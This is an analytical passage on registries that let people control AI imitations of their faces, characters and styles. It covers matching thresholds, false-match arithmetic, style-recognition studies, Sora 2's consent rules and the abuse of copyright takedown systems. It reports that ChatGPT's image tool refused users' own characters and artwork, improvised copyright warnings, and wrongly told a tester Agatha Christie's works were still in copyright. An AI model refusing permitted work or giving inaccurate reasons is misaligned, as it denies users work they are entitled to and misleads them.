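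Styles are the hardest entries to check, because applicants can prove who they are and which paintings they made without showing that no one else paints that way. If an illustrator honestly registered soft watercolour animals in waistcoats, her entry would still cover children's books going back a century. Copyright law generally protects particular works, not the style they share, so the registry's operator would have no public record to consult and would have to create its own test of distinctiveness. YouTube's Content ID already bars reference files that aren't distinctive enough, but staff still have to search for files that break the rule, such as recordings of nature sounds.

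If a registry accepts styles and lets registrants block outputs or charge for them, people will very likely squat on common styles. The Clearinghouse, the .eu sunrise and the classical recordings are all evidence of this risk. Publishing each application and giving others time to object would catch some of the squatting. The safest rule is to accept only particular works and characters.

The operator can also compare dates. Campbell's videos were already online when "Murphy Rider" filed claims on them. If a new entry matches material that was public before the entry's own files first appeared, a person should review it before any claim takes effect. The operator should not refuse such entries automatically, because honest owners often register late, after years of piracy.

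Permissions also become outdated. Actors change agents, a consent for one film ends with that film, and people die. Content ID keeps acting on ownership claims after the rights have expired because nobody has to tell YouTube when they end, and a registry of likenesses without end dates would very probably do the same. If entries expire, the operator can repeat the liveness check and ask for a current mandate at each renewal. However, people who miss the reminder lose protection, and they are likely to be the people with no agent to handle it. An operator could reduce this harm by continuing to look for matches after an entry lapses while suspending the power to act on them.

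The table sets the usual checks against these failures.

| Failure | Identity document | Liveness check | Proof of authority | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor enrols a living person | Helps | Helps, if the entry comes from the same live video | Not relevant | Limits the damage |
| Agent or heir has no authority | Identifies the agent only | No help | Main remedy | Ends old mandates |
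| Namesakes | No help | Helps, if permissions attach to the face or voice | No help | No help |
| Squatting on a common style | No help | No help | No help; needs a test of distinctiveness | Limits the damage |
| Stale permission | No help | Useful at renewal | Useful at renewal | Main remedy |

All of these checks take applicants time, so a registry that required them all from everyone would repeat Content ID's unequal coverage. Applicants without a guild or manager would probably give up first.

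Arnórsson and colleagues suggest a way to reduce that burden for copyright. Small owners would get broad access to matching and reporting tools, and would need stronger verification only to block or remove content or take its revenue. YouTube's likeness detection already separates matching from removal, since people who enrol get a list of matches and must request removal separately. But matching alone is riskier for faces than for songs. Falsely registering a song shows where people have used it, while falsely registering a woman's face could let someone find the new videos she appears in. A likeness registry therefore has to check identity before it shows anyone a match.

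## Deciding which outputs match an entry

Once an entry is in the database, software has to decide which outputs match it. For a registered recording, this is close to a question of fact, because a video either contains a copy of the recording or it doesn't. Generated faces and pictures that imitate someone's style resemble the original only to some degree, so the operator has to choose how much resemblance counts as a match.

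### Fingerprints, embeddings and name filters

A typical audio fingerprint records which frequencies are strongest at each moment and how far apart these peaks are. To find a copy, the software looks for a long run of peaks in the upload with the same spacing as in the reference file. Independent recordings almost never share such a run, so a match is strong evidence that the upload contains the registered material. Classical music is the main exception, because many performers play the same notes in nearly the same way, and Content ID repeatedly mistook one performer's recording for another's.

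Fingerprints don't work on generated faces, so operators use embeddings. A neural network turns each image into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and is trained to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person. Operators usually measure similarity with the cosine. To compute it, the software treats the two lists as vectors, scales them to length one, multiplies their corresponding numbers and adds up the products. Identical lists score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. Any score above the operator's threshold counts as a match.

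No similarity threshold sorts every case correctly. Pictures of one person differ with age, lighting and make-up, while sisters can look very alike. A higher threshold wrongly matches fewer sisters but misses more real matches. Registries for AI outputs must also match generated faces, which are often slightly wrong. A threshold strict enough to exclude a finance minister's sister might also exclude a crude deepfake of the minister that still fools people watching on a phone. Voice matching involves the same trade-off, with impressionists in place of sisters.

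A name filter looks for exact matches to listed words in the user's prompt, but it can't distinguish between people who share a name. In December 2024, ChatGPT stopped responding when users asked about certain people, including the Australian mayor Brian Hood and the law professor Jonathan Turley. The software developer Simon Willison noted that many of these people had complained about false statements the chatbot made about them. Only the consumer app had the filter, so developers using the same models through OpenAI's API could still use the names.

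Companies now also use language models for this step, and these can recognise a description as well as a name. Even so, checking the prompt seems to miss more than checking the picture. For its April 2026 image model, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and collected 685 that broke its rules. *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that the prompt check would have caught 77.2% of them, the image check 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%. In a slower mode, where the model reasons before drawing, the prompt check caught only 47.8%. The tests covered everything the company forbids, including violence and sexual content, with no separate figure for likeness. They also used only hostile prompts, so they don't show how often the checks refuse harmless requests.

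| Entry | Usual method | What a match shows | Likely wrong match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording, film or picture | Fingerprint | The output contains a copy | Near-identical performances; a shared sample |
| Face or voice | Embedding and threshold | The output resembles the person | Relatives, lookalikes, impressionists |
| Character | Image classifier or embedding, often with a name filter | The output resembles the design | Someone's own character of the same type |
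| Style | Embedding and threshold | The output shares technique, subject or mood | Artists of the same tradition |
| Any entry with a name, at the prompt | Name filter | The user typed the name | Namesakes; criticism and history |

### How false matches grow with the registry

Even a very accurate face matcher can produce mostly wrong matches if it compares enough outputs with enough entries. Suppose a platform checks 10 million outputs a day, of which 10,000 show a registrant. The matcher detects 95% of those, or 9,500. For each entry, an output that doesn't show the registrant has a one-in-a-million chance of matching.

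If each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a registry with 1,000 entries falsely matches about one output in a thousand. The platform then gets about 10,000 false matches a day along with its 9,500 correct ones, so about half of all matches are correct. With 100,000 entries, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 9.5% per output. The platform then gets about 951,000 false matches a day, and only about 1% of all matches are correct.

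| Entries | Right matches a day | False matches a day | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9,500 | About 10,000 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | About 99,500 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 9,500 | About 951,000 | 1% |

The software is equally accurate in all three rows. Each new entry adds about ten false matches a day, whether or not anyone makes fakes of that person. A film star's entry may also produce thousands of real matches, while a retired teacher's may produce none. The share of matches that are correct will therefore probably fall when a registry starts with famous people and then opens to the public. It would stay near half only if fakes increased in proportion to registrations, and at 100,000 entries that would mean one output in ten showed an enrolled person.

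The direction of this effect is almost certain for any operator that keeps its threshold fixed, but its size depends on invented numbers. Real errors are also spread unevenly across entries. Entries for people with a twin or a very common type of face will draw far more than ten false matches a day. YouTube gives no error rates on its help page for likeness detection, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table is closest to its system.

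Real volumes can be much larger than the example's. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reported that the company's image tools were producing 4 billion pictures a week, or more than half a billion a day. If OpenAI checked all of them against 100,000 faces at the example's error rate, it would get about 54 million false matches a day, more than any review team could look at.

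An operator could tighten the threshold. With 100,000 entries, a false-match rate of one in 100 million would restore the share of correct matches to about half, but the software would then miss more fakes, especially poor ones. Making fewer comparisons often has smaller drawbacks. If a video's title or the user's prompt names the minister, the software can compare the output with her entry alone, so it runs the one-in-a-million risk of a false match once instead of 100,000 times. This narrower check would miss a fake that nobody labelled with her name, such as an animation of an uploaded press photograph. An operator could keep the full search for those cases but require a higher score for a match.

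### Who owns a style

A face belongs to someone, but under US law no one owns an artistic style, because copyright generally covers only individual works. In its 2024 report on digital replicas, the US Copyright Office recommended a new federal law against unauthorised replicas of people but declined to recommend similar protection for artistic style.

An imitation can infringe copyright if it comes too close to a particular work, but it is hard to say how close is too close. The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026) quotes Robert Brauneis, a law professor at George Washington University, who told Bloomberg Law that AI can imitate individual creators' styles better and more cheaply than anything before it. That is a reason to reconsider the rule that the law doesn't protect style, which many artists want changed, but it doesn't settle who would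 own a style if the law protected it.

Artists learn their style from teachers, employers and rivals. A cartoonist who spent ten years at an animation studio might register her drawing style in good faith, even though the studio's founder drew that way before her and forty colleagues still do. If the registry accepted her entry, it would have to decide whether a match belonged to her, to the studio or to nobody. Software can't settle ownership, but researchers have tested whether it can tell one artist's style from another's.

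### How well software recognises a style

Many researchers measure style with the Contrastive Style Descriptor (CSD), a neural network trained on about half a million pictures with tags for artists, media and movements. CSD converts each picture into an embedding, and a new picture's score is usually the average cosine similarity between its embedding and those of a set of reference works. CSD's developers assumed that a score below 0.5 meant an artist's style was absent and a score above 0.8 meant it was present. *When Style Similarity Scores Fail* (Frochte, 2026) points out that they did not validate these cut-offs, and tests whether a high score is evidence of a particular artist.

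For each artist, Frochte's test takes the median cosine similarity between pairs of the artist's own works. It then subtracts the median cosine similarity between those works and the works of the closest other artist. Frochte calls the difference the discrimination gap. A negative gap means that the other artist's works typically resemble the artist's works more than the artist's own works resemble each other.

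The Russian landscape painter Isaac Levitan fails the test because two of his paintings typically have a lower CSD score (0.289) than a Levitan and a painting by his contemporary Ivan Shishkin (0.319). Both painted birch and pine forests under a low horizon. Levitan used softer colours and Shishkin painted trees with botanical precision, but CSD does not capture that difference well enough to tell them apart.

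On 1,645 public-domain works by 89 artists, the gap was negative for 20 artists, or 22.5%. For those 20, Frochte compared random pairs of the artist's own works with random pairs that included a work by the closest rival. The artist's own pair scored higher only 47% of the time, about chance level, compared with 69% for the remaining artists. The overall rate is more reliable than the result for any one artist, because the group of artists with a negative gap changed considerably when Frochte replaced the median with another average. Only three of the 20 gaps were clearly below zero.

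The failure rate rose with the number of artists, much as false face matches rise with the number of entries. In the ArtBench-10 collection, 11.3% of artists failed when Frochte compared 89 of them, and 39.4% failed when Frochte compared all 1,639. Adding an artist can create a closer rival but can't remove one. A style that looked distinctive when the registry opened could therefore stop being distinctive after a few thousand more people joined.

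Frochte found partial remedies. One correction lowers the score of works that resemble many others. On a version of the test that scores each picture against an artist's whole set, it cut the number of ArtBench-10 artists who failed from 479 to 298, out of 1,639. Comparing oil paintings only with oil paintings also helped, because the software can rate one painter's etchings and oils as less alike than two painters' oils. With only ten reference works per artist, between 19% and 28% of artists failed, and larger sets lowered the rate. An operator could therefore demand large portfolios, but young artists would then have the most trouble registering. None of the corrections removed the overlap between artists of the same tradition, which appeared in all four neural networks Frochte tried.

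In a second experiment, Frochte asked four recent image generators to imitate eight artists, four distinctive ones with a clearly positive gap and four with a negative one. He then ranked all 89 artists by how closely their reference works matched each picture. The intended artist came first for 88 of 95 pictures imitating the distinctive artists, but for only 1 of 92 imitating the others. Of the 24 pictures that imitated Levitan, 19 were closest to Shishkin's works. If Levitan had ticked "allowed with terms" in a registry and Shishkin had ticked "prohibited", the software would have blocked most of the pictures that Levitan was willing to license, because they matched Shishkin's entry.

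Frochte trained small add-ons for an image generator on the works of Levitan and two other painters with negative gaps, so that the generator would copy them more closely. For each painter, at least 85% of the resulting pictures still scored closer to the painter's rival.

An artist who passes the test can still be a poor entry. Francisco Goya's reference works in this collection were all etchings, and few other printmakers were present. When Frochte asked for etchings of Goya's subjects without mentioning Goya, all 18 pictures ranked closest to him. A registry that relied on this score would have matched them to Goya, although the score mainly reflected that they were etchings. For the Dutch portraitist Frans Hals, 10 of 18 pictures made without his name ranked closest to him.

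Deciding which styles to admit, the problem raised in the previous section, requires a test of distinctiveness. The discrimination gap is a candidate because it requires only reference works, not a legal record, but it would have to be one test among several. An operator would need to include rivals who use the same technique, repeat the test as the registry grew, and reject any applicant whose gap was negative. The artists Frochte studied are dead painters, mostly from the Western canon, and the experiment with generators covered only eight of them, so the rates may differ for living illustrators. Illustrators who work in the same popular online style could well be harder to tell apart than Levitan and Shishkin.

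Some art platforms ban pictures made with an artist's name in the prompt. Telling from the picture alone whether the user typed the name is a narrower problem than deciding who owns a style. Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) built a collection of 1.95 million pictures to test whether this can be done, in *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*. They inserted the names of 110 artists into the same prompts and tried several ways of recovering the name. No method was right more than 91% of the time in any test, and most did worse when the prompt was long and described other things as well.

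Su and colleagues also tested the simpler question of whether a picture's prompt had named any artist. Half the pictures in the test set had such a prompt, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The methods were right for 83% to 93% of pictures with short prompts, but for only 62% to 71% of pictures with the long prompts that real users tend to write. Enforcing a ban at that accuracy would penalize many people who had followed the rule.

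Training these methods on pictures from one generator did not help them on pictures from another, so an operator would have to collect new examples whenever a popular model appeared. Users also combine styles. In a sample of 10,000 prompts for the image generator Midjourney, 10.8% named several artists, and each added name changed the picture less than the one before. Su and colleagues did not test large models that handle both text and images, which might do better.

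A single score may be the wrong way to judge a match. Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Back with a Copy*, measured AI imitations of twelve living artists' work with five vision models that respond to different features, such as texture, colour and composition. They also asked the artists for their views, and concluded that style has several dimensions. One artist may be recognisable by her palette and another by how he arranges figures, so an operator that sets one threshold for everyone unknowingly holds registrants to different standards.

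### Blocking names instead of styles

Companies that want to restrict imitation have mostly blocked artists' names rather than measured style. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, updated in June 2026, bars people who sell AI pictures on the company's stock marketplace from using the names of artists, known people, characters or creative works in their prompts, titles and keywords. Adobe can read the titles and keywords but usually can't see the prompt, and the results of Su and colleagues suggest that it could not reliably infer a name from the picture.

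OpenAI controls both the prompts its image generators accept and the pictures they return. The generators have refused requests for the style of a living artist since DALL·E 3 in 2023, and the company repeated the rule when it built image generation into ChatGPT in March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*. Users were then turning family photographs into scenes in the style of the Japanese animation house Studio Ghibli. OpenAI clarified that it blocked the styles of "individual living artists" but allowed "broader studio styles", according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new image generator blurs copyright lines* (2025).

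This distinction is easy to apply with a word list but hard to defend as a rule about style. Studio Ghibli's look owes a great deal to the director Hayao Miyazaki, who was alive in 2025, so a user could get much of his style by typing the studio's name. The rule also doesn't protect living artists whose names are missing from the list.

OpenAI's tool applied the rule unevenly. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* found that the same kind of Ghibli request sometimes produced a picture and sometimes a copyright warning, and suggested that the language model was improvising the warnings. The tool let the Axios reporter turn many photographs into characters from *The Simpsons* but refused once, saying the series was copyrighted. Most of the refusals the reporter received came after the tool had drawn most of the picture, which suggests that many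 of the checks examined the output.

It is less clear whether the rule still applies to pictures. The system cards for two of OpenAI's 2026 image models, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5, describe checks on the prompt, uploaded pictures and the finished image, but don't mention artists' styles. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* breaks its test results down into categories such as hate, violence and political content, with none for style or copyright. OpenAI may still enforce the 2025 rule without mentioning it there. As of early December 2026, its clearest public statement on the matter is still the one from March 2025.

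ChatGPT has become more restrictive about imitating authors in text. On 15 July 2026 the research outlet No Latency published 35 test responses from five chatbots, in which ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but agreed to imitate dead ones. By 27 July it was declining both, according to The Next Web, and it told one tester that Agatha Christie's works were still under copyright. The Next Web infers that OpenAI had changed the restriction from living authors to authors still in copyright. That doesn't fit one of its own examples, Charles Dickens, who died in 1870 and whose works are out of copyright. OpenAI's published rules for its models contained no such restriction on text, so any account of the exact rule is a guess.

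Among the other chatbots in No Latency's test, Perplexity refused to imitate living authors, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot agreed with caveats about originality, and Google's Gemini agreed without caveats. A writer in July 2026 could therefore get a page in a living novelist's voice by switching chatbots.

Hajdari (2026) notes in *Copyright win* that prompts describing an author's style without naming the author may still produce that style. ChatGPT sometimes supplied the description itself. When a tester asked it to imitate John Steinbeck, it declined, then wrote a 750-word story of the Depression with stark naturalism and vivid rural landscapes. Su and colleagues found a similar gap in two newer image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, which often ignored artists' names but might still reproduce a style that the user described.

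A filter that blocks requests naming a registrant will almost certainly let through people who want an imitation and know how to describe it. It will also stop a student who asks for a Hemingway parody for a class on parody. But users can see exactly what triggered it, and outsiders can test it. If an operator insists on protecting styles, a name filter is far more predictable than blocking every picture above a similarity score, and it doesn't restrict other artists who paint in a similar style.

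### Sora 2

When OpenAI launched the video generator Sora 2, with a social app, at the end of September 2025, it set different defaults for faces and characters. Living people had to opt in by recording a "cameo", and could then control who generated videos of them and who watched the results. Characters were available unless their owners objected. eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* describes a first week full of videos of SpongeBob, Pikachu and Mario, including one of SpongeBob as a dictator giving a speech.

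The opt-out default for characters lasted only days. Talent agencies and studios told clients to opt out, and lawyers predicted lawsuits. In an October blog post reprinted by Cartoon Brew, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that rights holders would get finer control over characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness but with additional controls". OpenAI had moved most of the way from allowing characters unless rights holders such as Nintendo objected to allowing them only with permission.

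Neither rule covered dead people, who could not record a cameo and did not necessarily have a company to speak for them. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. until his daughter Bernice King complained and OpenAI paused the use of his likeness (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, 17 October 2025). Zelda Williams had also publicly protested videos of her father, the actor Robin Williams. By 20 October, OpenAI had issued new policies in response to concerns from Hollywood studios and actors' unions, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

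OpenAI's other products followed different rules. After the March 2025 changes to ChatGPT's image generator, famous people had to opt out if they didn't want users to make pictures of them, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images*. ChatGPT users could therefore make pictures of an actor who had never used either product, even though Sora protected that actor.

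A looser threshold for matching characters also blocks people who invented their own. On OpenAI's user forum, one ChatGPT customer wrote in *Image Generation Policy Limits My Creative Freedom* that the image tool had refused to draw characters from the customer's own stories because it took them for someone else's. The customer had visual and learning disabilities and couldn't draw without the tool. Another customer, in *The guardrail restrictions are making ChatGPT's image-generation tools almost useless*, complained of refusals when editing artwork the customer had made and owned. These two accounts, both about ChatGPT's image tool, don't show how common such refusals were. But they are consistent with how a character matcher would behave, since most invented wizards and space princesses borrow something from a famous one. A looser threshold would very likely benefit the owners of popular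 characters and hurt amateurs.

Sora did not run long enough to show how its controls would have settled. Disney had agreed to license characters for use in it from early 2026, but VentureBeat, citing The Hollywood Reporter, reported that the deal had been cancelled. OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. Its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April 2026 as the closing date for the app and website, and 24 September for the end of developer access. The app had "raised alarms in Hollywood" (AP, 2026), but Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the closure to a shortage of computing power and a wish to concentrate on business products. The closure is therefore weak evidence for or against opt-in controls.

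### What a similarity score leaves out

Suppose YouTube's software finds the finance minister's face in four new videos: the comedian's sofa sketch, a fraudulent advertisement in which she recommends a cryptocurrency, a television report that shows ten seconds of the advertisement to warn viewers, and a recording of her real budget speech. All four contain her face or a close copy of it, so all four can exceed the threshold.

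The budget speech would probably score highest, because the registry built its template from real video of her. The operator can't tell a real recording from a fake by resemblance alone, and the difference shrinks as fakes improve. To exclude real footage, which also turns up on YouTube's review lists, the operator needs a second test for signs of AI generation.

Marks added by the generator can help with this. OpenAI, for example, adds origin metadata and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, to the images its tools make. If a video carries such a mark, the operator knows that AI made at least some of it, but the operator learns little from a missing mark because some generators don't add one. The mark also can't distinguish the fraudulent advertisement from the news report, since both contain the same marked clip.

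The picture also does not show whether the person consented. If the minister's office commissioned a video that dubbed her speech into Welsh with a cloned voice, it would match as strongly as the advertisement. Sora's cameos dealt with this by attaching permission to user accounts, so the generator could check who was asking before making a video. A registry could keep a similar list of approved accounts and projects. This would work well inside a generator but less well after publication, because supporters would repost the Welsh video from accounts that were not on the list.

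Parody is the hardest of these to detect automatically. A large model can watch the sofa sketch and guess that it is a joke, and OpenAI already uses a model that reasons about what a user intended with a prompt. But viewers often recognise satire from things outside the video, such as the comedian's channel name or a caption. Someone could also cut the last ten seconds and repost the rest as leaked footage, which would be deceptive. An operator that had cleared the sketch on the comedian's channel would need to judge the repost separately, even though the matching software would give both almost the same score.

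## Choosing what a match triggers, and who exploits it

After the software finds the finance minister's face in the sofa sketch, the operator has to choose a remedy. A dishonest claimant gains something different from each remedy, so the choice affects what kind of abuse the registry attracts.

### What a dishonest claimant gains from each remedy

| Remedy | What happens to the output | What a bad-faith claimant can gain |
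|---|---|---|
| Refusal at generation | Nobody makes it | Silence, with no record that outsiders can see |
| Blocking | Nobody can watch it, or nobody in certain countries | Silence from the first hour |
| Removal on request | It disappears after some people have seen it | Silence, often for as long as the subject is news |
| Diverted revenue | It stays up and the claimant collects the advertising money | Money |
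| Label | It stays up with a notice that AI made it | Doubt about a genuine recording |
| Tracking | It stays up and the claimant sees viewing figures | Knowledge of where a work or person appears |

Diverted revenue made MediaMuv's false ownership claims profitable. PPC Land (2026) reports that YouTube's documentation describes monetising as the most common policy for music claims, and that rights holders can run advertisements on a claimed video even if the uploader has turned advertising off. Monetising suits a thief because the video stays online, so an uploader who never expected to earn much may not look into the claim.

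Claimants don't always get the remedy they choose. YouTube blocks any Short (a vertical video of up to three minutes) that runs longer than one minute and has an active Content ID claim, even if the claimant asked only for revenue or viewing figures. A fraudulent claimant therefore earns nothing from such a video, but YouTube still blocks it.

Platforms may also penalise the uploader's account. YouTube gives a strike to an uploader who doesn't contest a copyright removal notice, and generally closes accounts with more than two strikes. Two false notices against a channel therefore put the whole channel at risk, including videos that nobody has complained about.

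### Strikes and extortion

According to YouTube's *Complaint for Violation of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (2019), Christopher Brady of Omaha, Nebraska, used strikes to demand money from other people who made Minecraft videos. In January 2019 he sent notices against two videos on each of two channels, Kenzo and ObbyRaidz. He wrote under invented names and linked to other copies of the videos as proof that he had made them. YouTube removed the videos and gave both channels strikes.

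Brady then wrote anonymously to ObbyRaidz and demanded $150 by PayPal or $75 in bitcoin. He offered to cancel the strikes if paid and threatened to file a third if not. He demanded $300, or $200 in bitcoin, from Kenzo, who had more than 60,000 subscribers. The sums were small compared with the value of a channel that had taken years to build. YouTube learned of the scheme only when the two victims went public, and then restored the videos and lifted the strikes.

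That summer Brady sent four more notices, this time against a channel called Cxlvxn. Its owner filed a counter-notice, which had to include his home address, and YouTube forwarded it to Brady as the law requires. Six days after filing it, the owner announced that he had been swatted, meaning someone had made a false emergency call to send armed police to his home. YouTube inferred from the timing that Brady was responsible and had sent the notices to get the address.

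Brady settled within two months. He agreed to pay $25,000, accepted an injunction against further false notices, and admitted sending dozens of them, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Settles Lawsuit With Alleged DMCA Extortion Scammer for $25,000*. His published apology did not mention the payment demands or the police call, so those remain YouTube's allegations. However, YouTube quoted enough of the message to ObbyRaidz to leave little doubt about that demand.

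Extortion of this kind should be rare under YouTube's likeness rules. Likeness claims do not produce strikes or harm a channel's standing, according to PPC Land, so a claimant can threaten only the video being claimed. A claimant also has to show an identity document and a live face, whereas Brady used at least 15 online identities. Someone could still demand payment to lift the block on a valuable video, such as one with a sponsor and a deadline, but only under a verified name. However, YouTube's likeness tool also lets people send copyright requests from the same menu, and those can still lead to strikes.

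### Removal and the silencing of critics

People have used the copyright procedure to bury news stories. They copy an article to a website they control and give the copy an earlier date. They then send the host or search engine a notice claiming that the copy is the original and the real article was stolen from it. They often delete the copy afterward.

Much of the evidence comes from Lumen, an archive at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center that collects the takedown notices Google and a few other companies receive. Shreya Tewari, a research fellow there, found nearly 34,000 notices that appeared to use backdated copies. Thirty senders filed them, targeting 550 domain names, mostly news sites, according to Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022). The targeted articles generally concerned allegations of corruption, sexual harassment and other misconduct against the same set of people.

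A host that receives such a notice sees an article and an apparently older one with the same text. It could lose its safe harbour if it ignores the notice, while removing the article usually does it no harm. Many of these copies could be exposed if someone looked for an archived snapshot of the web.

The copies can be elaborate. Harvard Law School's *Shine on* reports that someone took over a Colorado woman's abandoned LiveJournal blog, filled it with backdated posts in Russian about a businessman with alleged ties to organised crime, and used them against a Ukrainian outlet's investigation. Google restored 52,000 links after the Wall Street Journal shared its findings with the company. Masson, then a law student at Osgoode Hall in Canada, describes a company that copied posts by the cryptocurrency critic Mike Burgersburg and misdated the copies, after which his entire blog went offline.

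Some firms sell this as a service. Lumen's researchers describe reputation-management agencies that build a website resembling a news outlet and file the notice on behalf of an invented journalist, so that the client's name never appears. The best documented of these firms is Eliminalia, a Spanish company. The French nonprofit Forbidden Stories obtained nearly 50,000 of its documents. OCCRP's *Eliminalia* reports that the firm's lawyers declined to answer questions about them, citing business secrets, and accused the journalists of bias.

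The leak named about 1,500 current and former Eliminalia clients, and journalists identified clients in 50 countries, according to Forbidden Stories' *The Gravediggers*. One client, Grupo Altavista, hired Eliminalia to remove dozens of articles that mentioned the company or its founder, including one by a Mexican journalist named Sánchez. He appealed unsuccessfully to his hosting company, DigitalOcean, and took the article down because he feared losing his readers. Sánchez called the result "a form of subtle censorship".

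Qurium's *Dark Ops Undercovered* reports that Eliminalia also falsely registered other people's articles with Safe Creative, an online service for recording authorship, so that it could cite the registrations in takedown notices. Consent registries that serve mainly as evidence, as the Human Consent Registry does for now, could be misused in the same way. A timestamp shows when someone registered an item, but a careless reader can easily take it as proof that the item belonged to the registrant.

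These campaigns have continued since the Eliminalia leak. Lumen's *Takedowns* (2024) describes almost 60,000 requests about a single Russian Olympic athlete, all using one of nine fixed descriptions that first appeared on 14 February 2024. One supposed sender, "Brandy Adkins", filed 14 notices on 24 June from 13 different places, including Moldova, Nicaragua and Western Sahara. Hewson Duffy, who found the pattern, suspected that a simple bot or low-paid workers sent the requests, and noted that the targeted articles might be sound journalism, malicious lies or a mix. Earlier that year, Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) found 180 notices with identical text from fake companies called "Media Corporation". One targeted a report about a solicitor who had failed to overturn being struck off.

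Lumen's counts cover notices that researchers judged suspicious, and a notice in the archive does not always lead to a removal. But the counts probably miss many campaigns. Tax Policy Associates found its notices by searching for an unusual phrase that the senders had reused. Duffy found the notices about the athlete by searching for her name, and their repeated wording showed that they were coordinated. A sender who had a language model write each notice from scratch would leave no repeated wording to find.

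### Competitors

A sender can also use notices to hurt a competitor. Google's *Complaint* (2023) accuses two men, whom the company believed to live in Vietnam, of using at least 65 Google accounts to file thousands of false notices asking Google to remove more than 117,000 web addresses from its search results. Most of the targets appear to have been shops selling printed T-shirts, and Google linked the defendants to sites in the same trade. Google suspected that the men's notices against more than half a million other addresses were also false.

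The notices were often crude. The senders posed as Amazon, Elon Musk, Taylor Swift and several sports teams, and on some notices they entered "TESTTT" or "this is funny game" as the company name. Google still delisted a significant number of the pages for a time. In Google's worst example, a large advertiser lost more than $5 million in revenue when notices against 35,000 of its web addresses cut its traffic during the 2022 holiday season. Google estimated its own loss from that episode at $2 million to $3 million. One account that Google connected to a defendant had posted a YouTube video promising a top search ranking in three minutes through fake complaints.

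All of this comes from Google's side of the case. Google's public statement, *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses*, makes the damage sound wider than the complaint does. It refers to the removal of "over 100,000 businesses' websites", but the complaint counts individual web addresses, tens of thousands of which belonged to one company.

Competitors have fewer ways to abuse a registry of faces, since each person can register only one. The most likely abuser is a creator who files claims against a lookalike or impressionist with a rival channel. A registry that accepts characters or styles would be much easier to abuse, because a company that had registered a common type of cartoon animal as its own could file claims against every rival that sells one.

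### How many notices are wrong

These cases show what abusers do, but not how common such cases are. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) made the most careful attempt to measure the quality of notices in general, in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*. They obtained all 288,675 unredacted notices that Lumen received between May and October 2013. A notice can list hundreds of links, so they counted each link as a separate request, about 108 million in all, and drew a random sample of 1,826 requests. Law students trained for the task compared the work named in each sampled request with the material it targeted.

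In 4.2% of the requests, the target was plainly not the work named. Urban and colleagues traced many of these errors to software that searched for keywords. For example, a British record-industry body tried to remove the film *The House of Usher* to protect the singer Usher. With a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points, the 4.2% rate suggests that between 2 and 7 million of the 108 million requests named the wrong target.

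A larger group, 28.4%, raised doubts about whether the request was valid. About half of those didn't clearly identify the protected work or the supposed copy, often because the link led to a page of search results. Another 7.3% of all requests targeted material that might have been fair use, such as remixes, mashups and covers. Urban and colleagues say only that these requests need a human check, not that they are invalid. Urban had earlier found serious questions about the copyright claim in 31% of notices from 2002 to 2005, when people wrote most of them by hand. The samples differ too much for a strict comparison, but automation seems to have greatly increased the number of doubtful requests without much changing their share.

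The sample has large gaps. Google received 99.4% of the notices, and almost all the requests concerned its web search, where a removal hides a link but leaves the page online. Google did not send Lumen its YouTube notices, so the study has no direct evidence about videos. A post on a University of Akron blog placed the study among "overblown reports that offer incomplete data". The complaint about coverage is fair, and Urban and colleagues discuss it at length. But some of the missing data would probably have raised the error rate. Google withheld some of the requests it had rejected. In 26% of cases the targeted material was gone when the reviewers looked, and they assumed the request was sound unless something else suggested otherwise. Google also helped fund the project, though Urban and colleagues state that no funder directed the work or saw the results before publication.

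The study's method limits what it can show about bad faith more than its coverage does. Reviewers checked whether the target matched the work named in the request, and a well-made backdated copy would pass that test because its text is the same as the target's. Only one request in the sample appeared to be aimed at a competitor. The 4.2% and 28.4% figures therefore mostly measure carelessness and are weak evidence of how many notices come from people like Eliminalia's staff.

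Urban and colleagues also took a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search. It is probably a better guide to likeness claims, because individuals and small businesses sent most of these requests, whereas agents for the big entertainment companies dominated the web search requests. Of the image requests, 70.2% raised serious questions. One person had sent more than half of all the image requests, all apparently invalid because they concerned something other than copyright. Without that person, the figure was 36.8%, and nearly one in six of the remaining requests raised doubts about whether copyright was the right complaint. The same confusion is likely in a registry open to everyone, with people using a likeness claim to complain about an insult, a broken contract or an unflattering photograph.

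### Five billion requests

The volume of removal requests has grown since that study. Google Search processed more than 5 billion in 2025, over 14 million a day, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. Fifteen years earlier, it handled 250,000 in a year. Link-Busters, a company that works for major book publishers, sent more than 3.2 billion of the 2025 requests.

Google removed about 54% of the addresses and took no action on about 3%. Another 8% were duplicates. The remaining 35%, more than 1.7 billion, were not in its index when the requests arrived. Google puts such addresses on a list that keeps them out of its results later. Many are copies of pirate sites at new addresses, which the senders' software finds or predicts before Google's crawler reaches them.

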